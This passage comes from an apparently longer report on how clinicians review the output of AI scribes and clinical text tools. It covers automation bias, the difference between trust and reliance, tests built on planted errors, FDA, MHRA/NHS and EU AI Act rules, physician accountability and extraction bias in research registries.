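Self-audits have a related weakness. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians assessed safety by auditing random notes themselves. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it. But a clinician who overlooked a wrong dose when signing may well overlook it again during the audit, especially if her memory of the visit contains the same mistake. An independent reviewer with the recording would be more likely to catch the error.

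### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's belief about the tool, and researchers usually measure it by asking them. Reliance is what a person does with the output, such as accepting a value without opening its source. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

Trust and reliance are often related. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, people with higher trust checked generated documents less completely. On average, respondents said they verified 70% of outputs line by line, which leaves 30% without a full check, and people may overstate how thorough they are. Logs of how long each draft stayed open would be somewhat better evidence than these self-reports.

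Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot of AI-generated summaries on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health, a New York health system. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated text than of physician-written summaries, but the senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. A hospital that measured only edits might have concluded that the AI drafts were better.

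Researchers must know which outputs are correct to tell good reliance from bad. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 100 extracted values, 80 of which are correct.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong value | 14 | 6 |

The reviewer accepts 90 of the 100 values, so a study that measured only reliance would report 90%. She makes the right decision on 82 (76 correct values accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected), but a colleague who accepts everything without reading it is right on 80, so the total mostly reflects the tool's accuracy. The two rows are more informative separately, since she accepts 95% of the correct values but rejects only 30% of the wrong ones.

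The four correct values she rejects also matter. Looking them up again takes time, and replacing them adds errors that the tool did not make. A campaign to make clinicians more suspicious could lead them to reject more correct values as well as catch more wrong ones.

The table can include omissions only if the tool has a fixed list of fields, because the reviewer can then accept or reject a blank field. A prose summary doesn't show that an allergy is missing, so researchers need a separate list of the facts it should have contained.

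### What explanations do to trust and reliance

Explanations should help people tell correct outputs from wrong ones, but they can also make every output more persuasive. In an early study of this problem, *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2015), Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan observed healthcare professionals using a prototype to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. Fuller explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Less detailed ones made participants question the system and rely too much on themselves. Displaying the system's confidence had only a slight effect.

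That study was exploratory and long predates language models, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews newer research that supports the same conclusion. Studies that measure only trust cannot detect over-reliance. For example, the higher trust in the spinal-scan experiment would be good if the physicians had been too suspicious before, but bad if they had already been too trusting.

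An explanation can seem harmless in a combined score. Suppose that with explanations the invented reviewer accepts 79 of the 80 correct values, up from 76, and 17 of the 20 wrong ones, up from 14. Her trust has gone up and she still makes 82 right decisions out of 100, but three more wrong values have entered the database. Whether avoiding three needless rejections is worth those three extra errors depends on what the values are for.

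A higher trust rating for answers with source links is just as ambiguous, because it does not show that anyone opened the links.

### What usability ratings are good for

The SUS still serves its purpose of measuring perceived usability, and it takes little effort to use. *Assessing the usability by clinicians of VISION* gives its internal consistency as 0.85 to 0.90, which means that people's answers to the ten items are closely related. *Max Well-Being* used it partly because earlier research had found it the most reliable such questionnaire for samples of eight to 12 people. But being more reliable than other questionnaires does not make an average SUS score precise when users disagree as much as they did about NLP-PIER.

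Ratings work best for comparing versions of the same tool with the same people. In the database-query study, 14 healthcare professionals tried one interface that handled each question separately and another that let them continue a conversation. The average SUS score was 68.2 for the first and 85.9 for the second, a large effect. A developer could reasonably pick the second on this basis, but would still need to find out whether users notice when a query leaves out half the patients.

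Scores on individual items can also point to specific faults. In both Pittsburgh tools, the two lowest-scoring items were whether users would need technical support and how much they had to learn first. One physician gave the incidental-findings tool 87.5 overall but the minimum on technical support. For software meant for people without NLP training, these low item scores are more useful than the average, and they suggest spending money on training materials or simpler controls.

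Ratings can also help predict adoption. According to *Helping patient educators meet health literacy needs*, scores on the Technology Acceptance Model, a different questionnaire about usefulness and ease of use, predict both current and future use. A hospital that ignores such ratings may buy an accurate tool that its staff don't use.

Poor usability can cause errors, such as the forgotten search filter in NLPReViz. Think-aloud sessions with a handful of people were enough to reveal that problem, so usability testing is a sensible first step, but a good usability score doesn't show that a tool is accurate. Everyone in the NLP-PIER study called the tool easy to use, but Hultman and colleagues report that task completion varied widely among participants.

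People also seem able to distinguish ease of use from usefulness if a questionnaire covers both. The software in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* scored 77.4 on the SUS, and 79% of participants disagreed that it was difficult to navigate. But only 51% agreed that it improved the quality of their assessments.

### Designing a test of safe use

A test of safe use has to measure the errors that remain in the finished document. Researchers can plant errors in a tool's outputs, have clinicians review the outputs as they would at work, and compare the finished documents with the correct versions.

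The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as a misread abbreviation or a planned test recorded as done, and are best taken from an audit of the tool. An absurd dose would make detection look too easy. Researchers also need to delete true facts from some drafts, since a test that only inserts false ones doesn't measure whether users notice omissions. The answer key should list the deleted facts before the test begins, because otherwise the person scoring the documents may not notice what is missing either.

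The frequency of the errors affects the result, because participants will soon start looking for them if every second draft contains one. If only one draft in ten contains an error, each participant has to review 50 drafts to encounter five. That takes almost four hours at 4.5 minutes per draft, the average editing time in earlier simulations. Splitting the work across several shifts would be more realistic than one long session and would keep the test from mainly measuring fatigue.

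The number of clinicians matters as much as the number of errors, because a careless reader will miss many and a careful one few. Suppose 20 clinicians each review drafts with ten planted errors and catch 60% overall. If all 200 results were independent, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, it grows to about nine:

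effective sample = total errors / (1 + (errors per person − 1) × correlation)

Dividing 200 by 1.9 gives an effective sample of about 105. If forty clinicians reviewed five errors each, the total would still be 200, but the effective sample would be about 143 and the margin of error about eight percentage points. A study of this size can estimate an overall detection rate, but it would need more clinicians to compare omissions with wrong doses, or residents with senior physicians.

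Time limits should be based on clinic records. Half of the participants could have the time that doctors at the hospital normally spend on a draft, and the other half could have as long as they want. Comparing the two groups would show whether participants miss errors mainly because they are rushed. If those without a time limit miss just as many, giving doctors longer appointments won't solve the problem.

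Evaluations should also include a group that works without the tool, since clinicians make mistakes in their own notes. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) calls for comparisons of clinical outcomes between scribes and other forms of note-taking. Some measures have no accepted standard. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a guide to evaluating ambient documentation, has no external pass mark for changes in note length and recommends clinician-written or finalized notes as the local baseline. The same kind of baseline would help with errors, because a drafted note with two errors could be better or worse than the doctor's own, depending on how many errors of similar severity the doctor would have made.

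Researchers can still give participants the SUS and a trust questionnaire afterwards. Collecting these alongside detection rates would finally let them test whether people who like a tool more catch fewer of its errors. This seems worth testing because physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues trusted the drafts but missed most of the faulty ones.

The test also needs repeating after several months of ordinary use, because pilot users are often unusually enthusiastic. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital where 28 physicians had 482 conversations with an assistant during a one-month pilot, about 17 each. In the five months after the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations, about three per user per month, although some users may have joined partway through.

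Voluntary feedback also fell after the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that routine use makes people less likely to report. A hospital that relies on complaints could mistake the drop in complaints for better software. REDI-ADS, the checklist proposed in the *Lancet Digital Health* review, includes error categories and technical testing before deployment and long-term safety monitoring afterwards. In the later rounds, researchers would need new planted errors of the same kinds and similar difficulty, because clinicians who remember the first set would appear to have become more careful.

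## Rules and responsibility for human review

Regulators often rely on clinicians to catch errors made by clinical language tools, but they rarely require the tools' makers to measure how many errors clinicians catch. In the United States and Great Britain, a tool can avoid regulation as a medical device partly because a professional reviews its output.

### The FDA's condition of independent review

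The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat patients, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted several kinds. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists these as software for patient records, administration, healthy lifestyles, and storing and displaying data, as well as some decision support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment.

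Decision support is exempt only if it meets four legal criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding.

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
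3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment.
4. Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language whom the tool is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient. In FDA's examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure meets the criterion because it shows how the patient's details match the guideline and whether any expected information was missing. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet it, even though its makers trained it on 100,000 cases, because it does not adequately disclose what information it takes from the record or which factors influenced its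 recommendation.

These recommendations concern what the professional can see. FDA says some makers may need to test usability, but it sets no minimum share of the software's wrong recommendations that users must catch. Neither a source link nor a notice about missing input can reveal a fact that the software read but didn't include in its output.

FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output, so a sepsis alert is a device. A doctor with half an hour to sign 20 routine notes has a similar problem, but FDA's test depends on the urgency of the decision rather than the doctor's workload.

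### AI scribes in the NHS

On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Great Britain, clarified when AI scribes count as devices. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarize a visit, draft a letter, or suggest codes for conditions mentioned aloud, with a clinician reviewing the result. A scribe that orders tests on its own or suggests diagnoses is a medical device.

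Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its maker's claims as well as its functions. An ordinary summarizing scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if the maker adds a disclaimer.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, launched in March 2026, makes users accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. Clinicians must check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". The guidance doesn't specify how long that is, so whether they can review notes properly depends largely on whether the hospital leaves time between appointments.

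The same guidance allows hospitals to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed the summary, unless they need them to monitor safety and accuracy. Deletion protects privacy, but an auditor then cannot independently check what the scribe left out. A hospital could keep a random sample of recordings for a limited time and delete the rest.

The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (version 3) requires hospitals to prepare a safety case and a hazard log, audit notes regularly, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also advises them to choose tools that make errors easy to correct. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask hospital boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, including when the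 supplier updates the AI model.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

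These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

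Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a standalone AI system is high-risk if its use is on a list that includes emergency triage. AI in a medical device comes under the Act's product rules, and is high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. A scribe that only drafts notes would probably not be high-risk.

Article 14 at least reflects the fact that a system's design affects whether people can oversee it. How much it helps will depend on how authorities test compliance. If a warning about automation bias is enough to comply, the article may not achieve much, since warnings alone seem to have little effect.

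### Usability engineering for medical devices

The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes a process for finding dangerous design faults in medical devices. The maker first specifies who will use the device, where, and for what. The maker then identifies mistakes that could cause harm, designs the interface to prevent them, and tests early versions with users. In a final evaluation, users carry out the tasks in which a mistake could be dangerous.

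The standard defines a "use error" as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. With a scribe, one such error would be a doctor signing a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy. The maker could test for this by giving doctors such a draft under realistic conditions and seeing whether they add the allergy.

Final tests are often small. FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. If one doctor in ten would overlook a missing allergy, a test with 15 doctors has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of revealing the problem. A test this size is useful for finding faults but too small to estimate how often doctors miss them.

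The standard separates use errors from "abnormal use", a deliberate departure from normal use that the maker cannot reasonably prevent through design. If busy doctors predictably sign notes without reading them, the maker should plan for that, even though it might argue that this is abnormal use. MHRA expects device makers to reduce the risk of foreseeable misuse through design first, then through other protective measures, and only then through warnings.

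### One scribe under three sets of rules

The table follows a hypothetical scribe as its maker adds features. The British column is based on the MHRA's examples. The other two columns are interpretations of general rules, not official rulings on scribes.

| Version | Great Britain | United States | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a note for the doctor to edit | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not high-risk |
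| Same software, advertised as guiding diagnosis | Device | Depends on the four criteria | Probably high-risk |
| Suggests diagnoses for non-urgent problems, with reasons | Device | Not a device if it meets the four criteria | Probably high-risk |
| Warns of possible sepsis | Device | Device | Probably high-risk |
| Orders tests without review | Device | Device | Probably high-risk |

If a draft note leaves out a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned and a doctor in England signs it, the doctor is accountable for the record. The hospital should audit notes, and NHS rules require the supplier to have its own safety documents, but the device rules do not require the supplier to show that doctors can spot such an omission. If the hospital deletes the recording after the doctor signs the note, an auditor is unlikely to spot the omission either.

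The simplest scribe therefore faces the fewest requirements, although it relies entirely on a person to catch its mistakes. A summary is usually less dangerous than an automatic order, which partly justifies the lighter requirements, but a missing allergy can be as harmful as bad advice. The maker could reduce this risk by adding an allergy field that the doctor must complete before signing, even if no rule requires it.

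### Why the physician answers for harm

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the US boards that license and discipline physicians. Under FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI and should be accountable for any resulting harm. Physicians must review records created with AI and be able to explain why they followed or rejected its recommendations. If the algorithm is too complex to explain step by step, they should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

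*Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) points out that the group's policy holds doctors responsible for their use of AI even if the hospital supplied the tool. The policy advises medical boards on professional discipline, while the courts decide who pays compensation.

FSMB's reasoning follows from the boards' authority, which covers physicians but not the tools they use. The boards also already hold physicians responsible for other tools. There are good practical reasons to make one person accountable, too. Patients know whom to ask, and the physician has usually met the patient and may notice when a note doesn't fit. If the physician, the hospital and the vendor shared the duty equally, each might assume another had checked. The threat of discipline also gives physicians a reason to read what they sign. Inadequate record-keeping was the basis for 6% of disciplinary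 actions from 2015 to 2019.

Holding physicians accountable prevents only the errors they could find by taking more care. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed most of the faulty drafts, and a doctor who reads a summary of 400 notes cannot tell from the summary which facts are missing. Asking physicians to interpret a complex algorithm has a similar weakness, because a language model's own explanations are unreliable.

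British doctors objected to the MHRA's decision. A BMJ Group news report describes concern that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that scribes not only transcribe but also select what is important enough to include. The college warns that when a scribe leaves something out, more of the responsibility will now fall on clinicians and hospitals.

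The objection is strong, but it does not excuse physicians from checking. A doctor who signs a note describing a physical examination after a telephone call could easily have noticed the mistake. A doctor who misses one old note among hundreds is much harder to blame if the tool gave no sign that the note existed. Boards could ask what a careful physician would have found with the time and information available.

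FSMB is revisiting the subject through a new workgroup that will draft recommendations for state boards, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). For such tools, it is less clear which physician a board could hold responsible.

### Giving makers and hospitals part of the duty

Toolmakers can prevent errors that physicians are unlikely to see, and hospitals control review time, training and the choice of tools. Rules could give both defined duties without releasing physicians from their own. For example, the rules could require toolmakers to test whether users notice omissions, and hospitals to provide enough time for review.

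Liability law already supports some sharing of responsibility between healthcare organizations and software makers. NHS England warns that NHS organizations may be liable for harm from AI products and cannot always pass their duty of care to someone else, although there is little case law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so patients harmed by defective software will be able to claim against its maker. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

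Hospitals can also monitor signed notes by sampling. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 scribe notes a month. An independent reviewer compares 200 random notes with their recordings after doctors have signed them, and finds serious errors in ten, or 5%. The true rate is then probably between about 3% and 9%. At ten minutes per note, the audit takes about 33 hours.

The audit corrects ten notes and leaves about 490 faulty ones in the records, so it cannot replace the doctor's check. But it can show the hospital that doctors are missing errors, and which kinds. If six of the ten notes omit allergies, the hospital can change the template or switch off the feature, which no individual doctor could do for the whole hospital.

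### Research tools and the patients they affect

Many of the research tools that domain experts use fall outside these rules. A program that annotates notes, searches old records or fills a research database is usually not intended to diagnose or treat the people in those records, so it generally isn't a medical device. The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and NHS England's March guidance on scribes does not cover research use. Ethics review and privacy law still apply, but they mainly protect the people whose records researchers use and generally don't set a minimum recall for an extraction tool.

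Errors in research can still harm patients. Suppose a registry compares two anticoagulants, each taken by 1,000 patients. Drug A causes 80 serious bleeds and drug B causes 50. The department that prescribes most of drug A writes "GIB" for gastrointestinal bleeding, and the extraction tool often misses the abbreviation.

| | True bleeds | Share found | Bleeds in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 60% | 48 |
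| Drug B | 50 | 96% | 48 |

The registry shows the drugs as equally safe because the tool missed a larger share of the bleeds for drug A. If it had missed the same share for both drugs, drug A would still have looked 60% riskier. Every bleed in the registry is real, so checking the source links would not reveal the problem. The overall recall of 74% does not show this difference, so researchers need to measure recall separately for each drug.

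If a treatment guideline is based on the study, doctors elsewhere may prescribe drug A to patients who would have been safer on drug B. Those doctors never see the original notes or the extraction tool, so they cannot review what it extracted. Other researchers may also reuse the registry for years.

Data extracted from free text in health records gets more scrutiny when a company submits it to support a drug application. In its 2024 guidance on using health records as evidence, the FDA expects sponsors to validate their extraction methods. Academics studying the same drugs may not have to do this unless a journal or funder requires it.
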